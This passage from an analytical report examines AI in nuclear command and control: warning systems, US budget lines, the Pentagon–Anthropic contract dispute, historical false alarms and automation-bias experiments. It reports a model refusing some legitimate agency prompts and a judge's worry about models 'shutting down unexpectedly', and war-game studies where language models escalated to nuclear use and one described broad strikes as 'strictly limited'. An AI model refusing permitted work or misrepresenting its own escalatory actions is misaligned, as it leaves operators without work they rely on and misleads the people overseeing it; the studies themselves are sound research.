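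Leaders would probably make this comparison during a crisis, when their estimates are least reliable. A frightened president might put the chance of an attack that month at 10 per cent. A machine that halved it would seem to reduce the risk by five percentage points, a hundred times the benefit in the calm-year example, and almost any accident rate would look acceptable. If the true chance was 1 per cent, he would be overestimating the machine's benefit tenfold. Accidents would also become more likely during the crisis, because forces would be moving on both sides and an enemy would be interfering with sensors.

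Computer analysis can reinforce a state's fear of attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

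A retaliatory system also loses its deterrent benefit if the enemy does not know about it. Yarynich told Hoffman it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because American planners who were unaware of it had no reason to fear it. The Soviet government could still have gained the other benefit, a calmer leadership in Moscow.

Announcing a system does not fully solve the problem. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a government would be unlikely to show rivals its source code, in case they found a weakness, and that any state could falsely claim to have automated its weapons. Rivals might suspect a bluff, particularly since leaders seldom like giving up control. A state with a real system would then bear the full risk of an accident for little deterrence. A successful bluff would deter rivals without that risk.

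## What militaries are building, compared with what they promised

No nuclear-armed state says it is building a machine to decide on a launch. Several say they are bringing AI into the work around that decision, but the evidence varies in quality. Official documents, such as laws, court orders and published strategies, are the strongest evidence. A budget line shows that an office asked for money for some purpose, but the software may not work or be used. A speech shows what a commander wants an audience to hear. For Russia and China, the only evidence is often what outsiders infer from satellite pictures, tenders or a rival's intelligence. The United States publishes far more than the others, so it may look busier here by comparison than it really is.

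### Rebuilding the American system

According to Hays, many parts of American NC3 use analogue technology that engineers are only now replacing with digital equipment. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* puts the cost of renewing the whole system at about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Very little of this spending is known to be for AI. But the overhaul makes it possible to add AI later, because software can sort warning data only if the data arrive in digital form from systems that can exchange them.

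The largest visible item is a $13 billion fleet of flying command posts, from which leaders could direct a war if an attack destroyed their headquarters. Contractors are converting four Boeing 747s in Ohio, and the Air Force expects the first in the early 2030s. A second project, "Looking Glass-Next", is at an earlier stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports that the Air Force may buy new aircraft for it or use the converted 747s. Both projects should make it more likely that someone with authority survives and can give an order, which weakens the case for automatic retaliation.

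The budget totals are too broad to reveal much about AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the fiscal 2027 request included $71 billion for nuclear forces and NC3 together, according to the U.S. Department of War's *War Department's $1.5 Trillion Budget Proposal Includes Sizable Nuclear Triad Investment*. (The Trump administration also calls the Department of Defense the "Department of War.") Most of that money could go to submarines, bombers and missiles.

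Two smaller items in the fiscal 2026 request are more relevant to AI in nuclear command and control. The Air Force asked for $40.1 million to test and connect the parts of the NC3 system, according to HigherGov's *NC3 Integration*, and $15.9 million to develop prototypes of the next generation, according to HigherGov's *NC3 Advanced Concepts*. Together they come to $56 million, or about 0.4 per cent of an average year's spending under the $154 billion estimate. Both items would fund NC3 engineering in general, not AI specifically. The Pentagon may also be paying for relevant AI through secret or conventional programmes.

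One budget line does mention AI. HigherGov's *Command Control Communication and Computers C4 STRATCOM* describes funding for Strategic Command to develop machine learning for "targeting and mission assurance analysis tools". Mission assurance means working out what a force depends on, such as a power station or a communications cable, and what would happen if that failed. An error in this work would be serious, but analysts would usually have time to find it. Targeting is closer to the president's decision, because Strategic Command prepares the options in the "football". The description does not state whether the tools are for nuclear targets, conventional ones or both, but it is the most specific public evidence that AI is entering the work of the people who write American nuclear plans.

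### The link to the joint command network

AI could also reach nuclear command through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network that the Pentagon is building mainly for conventional war. It is meant to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, in which the network is meant to "sense", "make sense" and "act". Satellites, ships and aircraft collect data, software organises and analyses it, and commanders use the result. AI belongs mostly to the middle stage, which is meant to work with increasing speed and autonomy.

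The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in an October 2024 speech that superiority in AI allowed "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* quotes the speech.

A connection of this kind could help a president with seven minutes, because a ship's radar is another independent sensor that might confirm or contradict what a warning satellite reports. But the merged picture could also pass on a mistake. Suppose the software labels a group of conventional missiles as nuclear because their launchers look alike. An officer in a regional headquarters accepts the label, and it appears on a screen in Omaha as fact. Strategic Command would then have received an AI judgement without having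 bought any AI for NC3. Shanahan's worry about machine-written intelligence from outside the nuclear system applies here too.

The strategy is an official document, so the intention to connect the systems is well established, but how far the work has progressed is much less clear. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, was still recommending a framework to guide the Pentagon's investments in the network and measure its progress. Hays adds that responsibility for NC3 remains split among several organisations, and does not want nuclear safety to fall behind the other aims of modernisation.

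The table shows where each programme meets the launch sequence.

| Programme | Steps it touches | Role of AI | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying command posts and Looking Glass-Next | The president's conference; sending the order | None established | Budget and testimony |
| NC3 Integration and Advanced Concepts | Links from the president to the forces | Not specified | Budget lines |
| Strategic Command's targeting tools | Preparing options | Stated purpose | Budget line |
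| Mission-assurance tools | Keeping sensors and links working | Stated purpose | Budget line |
| JADC2 | Warning; the briefing to the president | Central to "make sense" | Official strategy |
| Golden Dome | Interception, which is outside the launch sequence | Stated, but vague | Speeches |

### What Strategic Command says it wants

In his October 2024 speech, a few weeks before the Lima meeting, Cotton said AI would give commanders an advantage in making decisions, but insisted that a human must decide. He went further in testimony in March 2025, telling senators there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture", in a passage that Hays reprints. He said the command needed data scientists and advanced computing at several levels of secrecy to do this.

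The word "gap" suggests that in early 2025 the command had not yet adopted much AI of this kind. But the phrase "nuclear systems architecture" is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's finding, six months later, of no sign that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3.

Cotton ended the passage by repeating the 2022 promise of a human in the loop. He evidently saw no conflict between the plan and the promise, and there need not be one, since an officer could use AI to compare radar tracks and still be responsible for the warning. The testimony did not cover whether the officer would be doing anything useful.

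Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept the same direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he wanted to turn an advantage in data into an advantage in decisions and then in fighting. At Strategic Command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, he said the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He named these as two parts of a larger effort, which does not establish that the AI is going into NC3. Cotton's testimony remains the better evidence of intent.

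The Pentagon's wording about human control has since varied. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the *Washington Post* that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that no policy under consideration would give that decision to AI (*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The official's statement covers about as much as the Lima statement. Three months later the administration's report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference again included "informing" and "executing". The official was probably answering a narrow question rather than announcing a retreat, but an officer who had only the February statement would not know that the promise extended to his warning software.

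### The contracts, and the quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon buys its most capable language models from private companies, so the companies' terms can limit how it uses them. In 2026 it fought one of them, Anthropic, over such limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked its models or switch the models off after delivery. The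 Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's case was partly about principle and partly about engineering. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and attacking targets. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models too unreliable for them. He said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of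 joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, since AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a full picture of a person's life.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use a weapon within the law. A Pentagon official put this argument in practical terms in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026): "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The department also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

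If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing more about who could forbid a weapon than about any planned one. Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract, while the Pentagon was willing to state a policy, which it could change without asking a supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide the technology, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

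Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude running inside the Maven targeting system. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

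It had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. So far it has won in one and lost in the other.

- **San Francisco, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company undisputedly had no "backdoor" into models it had delivered.
- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

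On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

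The two judges were considering slightly different dangers. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during a war, and Judge Lin found nothing to support that. Katsas's concern could arise without anyone tampering with the system, because a model can refuse a request as a result of how its developer trained it. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Testing reduces the danger but cannot cover every request a crisis might produce. A model from any NC3 supplier could violate the always/never requirement, either by refusing a valid request or by complying with one it should refuse.

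### Whether nuclear weapons were at issue

Some coverage made the quarrel sound like one about nuclear war because of a hypothetical question Michael put to Amodei, which has been reported in several versions. In Albergotti's account, from early December 2025, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, the weapon is a single intercontinental missile and the meeting is a month later. On a podcast in March, Michael described a Chinese hypersonic missile with 90 seconds to respond, and connected the argument to Golden Dome, according to Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon tech chief reveals clash with AI company over autonomous weapons*.

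Anthropic called the account of Amodei's answer "patently false" and said every draft of its contract language had permitted missile defence. In his declaration to the court, which is more general than the press versions, Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Both sides may be remembering parts of the same conversation, one about exceptions in general and the other about missile defence, which the company says it had already permitted. By 24 February, at least, Amodei was telling Hegseth that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

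The nuclear weapon in the story was the enemy's, and neither side is reported to have asked for or refused a role for Claude in launching American nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in early March that its only concerns had been the two exceptions.

After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes and maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company. These instructions are in official records, so Claude was certainly in use somewhere in the agency's programmes. But the agency plays no part in launch decisions, and its laboratories' work with a language model could range from chemistry to paperwork.

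Anthropic's terms would have only partly protected the nuclear promise. Their ban on fully autonomous weapons would seem to cover a dead hand, which launches without a human order, but not the program that ranks threats for a president, since a person still decides. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" would permit the ranking program, and whether it permitted a dead hand would depend on section 1638. Neither contract would have specified how much AI may influence a warning.

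The dispute matters more for its effect on suppliers. By February Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too, according to Pentagon officials. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other companies now have a fair idea of how much business they could lose by writing a nuclear limit into their terms. Unless the courts change that, the limit will have to come from the government.

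### China

China is visibly modernising its nuclear forces, but its use of AI in them is hard to see. The best official account is the Pentagon's report of December 2025, though the Pentagon is a rival. The quick satellite alerts it describes are not evidence of AI, because ordinary software with fixed thresholds can raise an alert just as quickly. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build its missile-warning system, so some of the methods may be Russian and quite traditional.

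Procurement records show Chinese military units buying AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The purchases included tools for intelligence analysis, target recognition, drones, maintenance and command. This places AI firmly in Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and in conventional command. However, the contracts are six years old, and an army would be unlikely to use public contracts like these to buy a classifier for its nuclear warning centre.

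Chinese military writing supports the same conclusion but has the opposite weakness, because it describes many ambitions and little equipment. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and officers have written a great deal about using AI to decide faster than an opponent. These articles show what the armed forces discuss but not necessarily what their policy is, since someone writing in a military journal may be describing a policy, lobbying for one or trying to get promoted.

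China will probably use AI in early warning if it has not started already. It wants to be able to fire before an attack lands, its sensors are new, and it has plenty of engineers who could do the work. Neither the Lima statement nor the November 2025 white paper clearly rules this out.

### Russia

The only public evidence of AI in Russian nuclear command is the unconfirmed report about Perimeter's software. The procurement records from Kosvinsky Kamen are much stronger evidence, but they only show construction. Russia's early-warning satellites and radars certainly use automatic processing, as other countries' do, but how much of it now involves machine learning is unknown.

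Two of Russia's new delivery systems raise a different problem, because they have to steer themselves for a long time. Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in 2018, and announced tests of both in October 2025. If a torpedo travelled 5,000 kilometres across the ocean at 100 km/h, the trip would take 50 hours. For most of that time it would be deep under water, where radio barely reaches, and would have to avoid obstacles and perhaps pursuers on its own.

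A leader chooses the target and gives the order, and the torpedo then navigates, as a ballistic missile does for half an hour. On the ordinary reading, that isn't a machine deciding to use a nuclear weapon. No Russian document establishes that either weapon can choose a new target. But the torpedo's journey is so long that a war might end, or a warning turn out to be false, while it was still on its way, and its owner might be unable to call it back. The United States has promised human involvement in ending nuclear use as well as in starting it. Russia has promised only that people play a "decisive role", and they could play that role at launch even if the torpedo exploded days later, when nobody still wanted it to.

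### Britain and France

Britain and France are both investing in military AI, but neither has disclosed any in nuclear command. Britain's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons across the services, similar to JADC2. France set up an agency for military AI in 2024. Both projects are primarily for conventional forces. Each country keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol and could retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither has much reason to use software to process warnings faster.

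### Promise and practice compared

Much of what worries critics falls outside the wording of governments' promises, so a government can pursue it in good faith without breaking them. The American promise about "informing" the president does cover warning and planning software, but compliance depends on what officers do with the output, which outsiders cannot see.

| Promise | Known practice | Do they conflict? | What is unknown |
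|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 (US and China): human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both are improving their warning systems; neither is known to be automating the decision (official documents; inference for China) | No breach known. The words never covered AI in warning | How far software shapes what either president would see |
| US policy, 2022 and 2026: a human in the loop for informing and executing decisions | AI tools for targeting (budget line); NC3 to join JADC2 (official strategy); AI sought for nuclear systems (testimony) | No breach known. The words do cover this work | Which tools are in use, and what the human has to check |
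| US law, section 1638: positive human actions in carrying out the order | New aircraft and digital links (budget); no automatic launch known | No | Whether AI will route or validate orders |
| Shenzhen, 2026, in Bessent's account: AI not autonomous in major military actions | AI ranked targets in Iran, with people making the final choice; a contractor has proposed "on the loop" fire control for Golden Dome (official statements; speech) | Possibly, if automatic interception counts as a major action | Whether a written text exists; what "major" means |
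| China, 2025: human responsibility; "relevant" weapons under human control | Faster warning (Pentagon report); AI for ISR and command (procurement records) | No breach known. Warning software is probably outside the words | Whether AI interprets Chinese warning data |
| Russia, 2026: people play a "decisive role" | A larger command bunker (procurement records); self-steering nuclear weapons (speeches) | No breach known. Navigation after launch is outside the words | How much Perimeter can do without people; whether Poseidon can be recalled |
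| Britain, 2022: political control, whatever AI it uses; also the joint paper on informing decisions | A conventional targeting network (official document) | No breach known. The strategy allows AI; the joint paper would limit it | Whether any AI supports the submarine force's command |
| France, 2022: the joint paper | An agency for military AI (official document) | No breach known | Whether its work extends to nuclear command |

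## Whether the human decision stays real when AI supplies the warning and the options

The promises of human control do not settle how much judgement a leader keeps when software prepares the evidence and the options. This is already a practical question. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help to interpret "vast data streams".

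### How a leader can decide without judging

Software that sorts thousands of sensor readings has to leave nearly all of them out of its summary. A president can ask a general what was left out, but a general who has seen only the summary can't answer. Merging the readings also hides how they are related, so three reports that all rely on one radar can look like three separate confirmations.

Kimball worries about menus of options generated by algorithms. These have a similar effect, since the program may have left out the option of waiting an hour. AI could also lengthen the list. Austin Long, an MIT scholar who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, thinks it could help planners prepare options that no existing plan contains.

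Long's essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows how gradual the change could be. American presidents have a paper binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, the "Black Book". Long imagines putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding three-dimensional displays, then links to databases. Next the software predicts what the president is trying to find out. Finally it recommends courses of action, with arguments for and against each. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. There is no obvious point at which an official would have to announce that the president had stopped deciding for himself.

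Faster analysis can also make waiting harder to defend, because an assessment may look complete after four minutes. But at the Federation's February 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because slow diplomacy through human channels gives both sides time to hold back.

People also cannot quickly find out why the software gave a particular answer. As Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the "rules" inside an advanced machine-learning system are a very large set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. A language model will write out reasons on request, but they may not be what produced the answer.

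All this increases the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In nuclear warning, the first error is the greater worry because almost every alarm will be false.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million in each alert period, the time covered by a single assessment from the system. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 periods.

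Over 100 million periods there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm means an attack would be about 1 per cent. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be about 1,000 of them, and the chance would rise to about 9 per cent. Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change either figure.

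An officer who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could easily think an alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack. That confuses the chance of an alarm during an attack with the chance of an attack given an alarm. The table shows how other evidence changes the chance that an attack is under way.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor, calm period | 1% |
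| The same, with ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| One sensor in a crisis that makes attack 100 times likelier | 50% |
| The same crisis, but false alarms are also ten times more common | 9% |
| Two independent sensors both report an attack, calm period | 99% |
| Two sensors both report, but a tenth of each one's false alarms have a shared cause | 9% |
| One sensor reports, and a second that should see the attack does not | 0.01% |

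Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving the first, provided that a fault in one does not make a fault in the other more likely. A computer that merges the two feeds can destroy that independence, because an error in the merging looks like agreement between the sensors. This is the strongest technical reason to keep some evidence from passing through the AI.

Context matters almost as much. An officer is right to doubt a lone alarm in a calm month, but the same alarm deserves more attention in a crisis, although false alarms may also be more common then. A program trained mostly on peacetime data could get both adjustments wrong.

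The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. A frightened leader would start with a much higher estimate and find the same alarm far more convincing.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A sensor's reported confidence can be misleading. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American West Coast falsely reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted point of impact was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon, an unlikely target for the opening strike of a war. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, described the event that day in a memorandum (Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*).

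#### November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The usual explanation is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. Exercise software that was being used for a test had somehow passed into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. (The call in the title, to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, is a famous part of the story, but its date and details are now in doubt.)

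The display's designers had deliberately made it convincing. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president aboard. Officers meanwhile contacted the radar sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it became clear about six minutes after the alarm that neither the radars nor the satellites had detected an attack.

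*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, another account from the same organisation, says officers were sceptical from the start partly because tension with Moscow was low. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations at the time as already difficult. Context helped the officers doubt the alarm, but people can read the same context differently.

Lin judges that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated this attack as real, but that depends on where the AI got its data. If it read only NORAD's merged picture, the attack would have been indistinguishable from a real one. If it was also connected directly to each radar and satellite, it could have detected that the live sensor data didn't match the picture. The officers caught the mistake by making that comparison, and software could do it too if engineers built the separate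 connections.

#### May and June 1980

A computer fault caused the next year's alarms. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a small computer at NORAD sent missile counts to the other command posts. It should have sent a string of zeros when no missiles were in the air, but it began inserting random 2s.

On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command falsely showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Six minutes after the first display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. NORAD reported that the country was not under attack, and the emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the false alarm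 began.

Brown wrote that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start, because their screens showed no readings from the sensors. NORAD's screen never displayed the false numbers, since its data arrived by another route. The numbers also looked random, unlike the recognisable attack pattern of 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

After 3 June, engineers installed software to stop the bad data, but the error recurred on 6 June and the bomber crews started their engines again. A similar error on 28 May had lasted six seconds, and nobody had acted on it. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

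AI would have added little here. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, concluded in 1981 that changes to the messages and better error checking should prevent such alarms. An anomaly detector could have flagged the impossible jumps in the count. But a language model asked for a short briefing might have done harm by turning nonsense numbers, which at least looked broken on the raw display, into a tidy paragraph about a growing attack.

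#### September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the hardest of these cases because the false signal came from a real sensor. A new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more. Pavel Podvig attributes the error to software that misread difficult lighting, and the common explanation is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false. In the usual account, which rests heavily on his own later interviews, he distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

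The ground radars could not detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon, so the lack of detections in the first minutes was weak evidence that none had been launched.

A modern image classifier might have recognised the reflections if its developers had trained it on enough examples, but they would have had few from a new satellite. A classifier can also assign high confidence to its reading of an image unlike anything in its training data. Software could have applied Petrov's rule about the size of an attack too, but that rule is a guess about American strategy, and a real attack might start with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

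Petrov's doubts kept a false report from reaching nervous Soviet leaders as a confirmed one. Calling his decision the only thing that prevented a nuclear war, as some accounts do, probably goes too far, since Soviet planners normally expected to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

#### What the record can support

In June 1980 Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. The known cases are consistent with this, but they are few and occurred in favourable conditions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents, argued that the result could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with an alarm, or if officials had been more tense. Bruce Blair thought safeguards weakened in the late 1970s once American war plans included launching under attack.

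The officers also did not prevent every consequence. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines to protect the planes, even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Soviet warning officers might have seen those preparations and responded with their own. An unnamed American defence official, asked in 1980 whether such a chain reaction was possible, could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

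### How far people follow a machine

Experiments offer some evidence about whether officers would challenge AI as those duty officers challenged their screens. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

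Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

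Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already right, who had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. The 702 members of the public played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

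Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, and it made little difference whether the source was a person or a machine. This is roughly how a good officer should behave if the description is true, but a supplier could exploit the same habit by overselling a warning system.

Military education may explain the cadets' better results, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment did not assign anyone to training. In the statistical model, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who would follow bad advice. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half the cadets invited took part. Spotting aircraft in an exercise for a tiny amount of course credit is also very different from responding to a missile warning.

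Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an earlier experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in the same nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. If military staff follow the same pattern, a one-day course could leave them more trusting of AI without making them much better at spotting its errors.

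Reliable warning systems can also be dangerous, because operators may come to trust them too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a warning program worked perfectly for ten years, its operators would have good reason to believe its first false alarm.

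Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. In 1980 Brown raised a similar concern when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

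None of these experiments tested whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, and none involved presidents or nuclear commanders. They support the modest conclusion that people differ a good deal in how readily they follow bad advice, and that a human in the loop catches some errors and misses others.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

For several years, researchers have studied what language models choose in a crisis. In war games run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, most of the models escalated. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and very different methods.

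In Payne's 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders over a total of 329 turns. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

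| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini's 7 per cent in the last column represents one game, in which it chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two games, but it did not choose all-out war in either. Payne's simulation included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and in both games an accident turned an already severe choice into all-out war.

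GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the last, describing the strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. An adviser who had seen only the early turns would have thought the model cautious, and its description of the strikes would have sounded reassuring in a briefing.

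The games show what these models can do under certain rules, and those rules affect the results. The games had winners and losers, the prompts gave the leaders personalities, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. The sample is also small, with fourteen appearances per model.

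Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a much larger sample instead of a long game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and some of the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

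Among the models, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 per cent of its escalation answers, and GLM-4.7, from another Chinese developer, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

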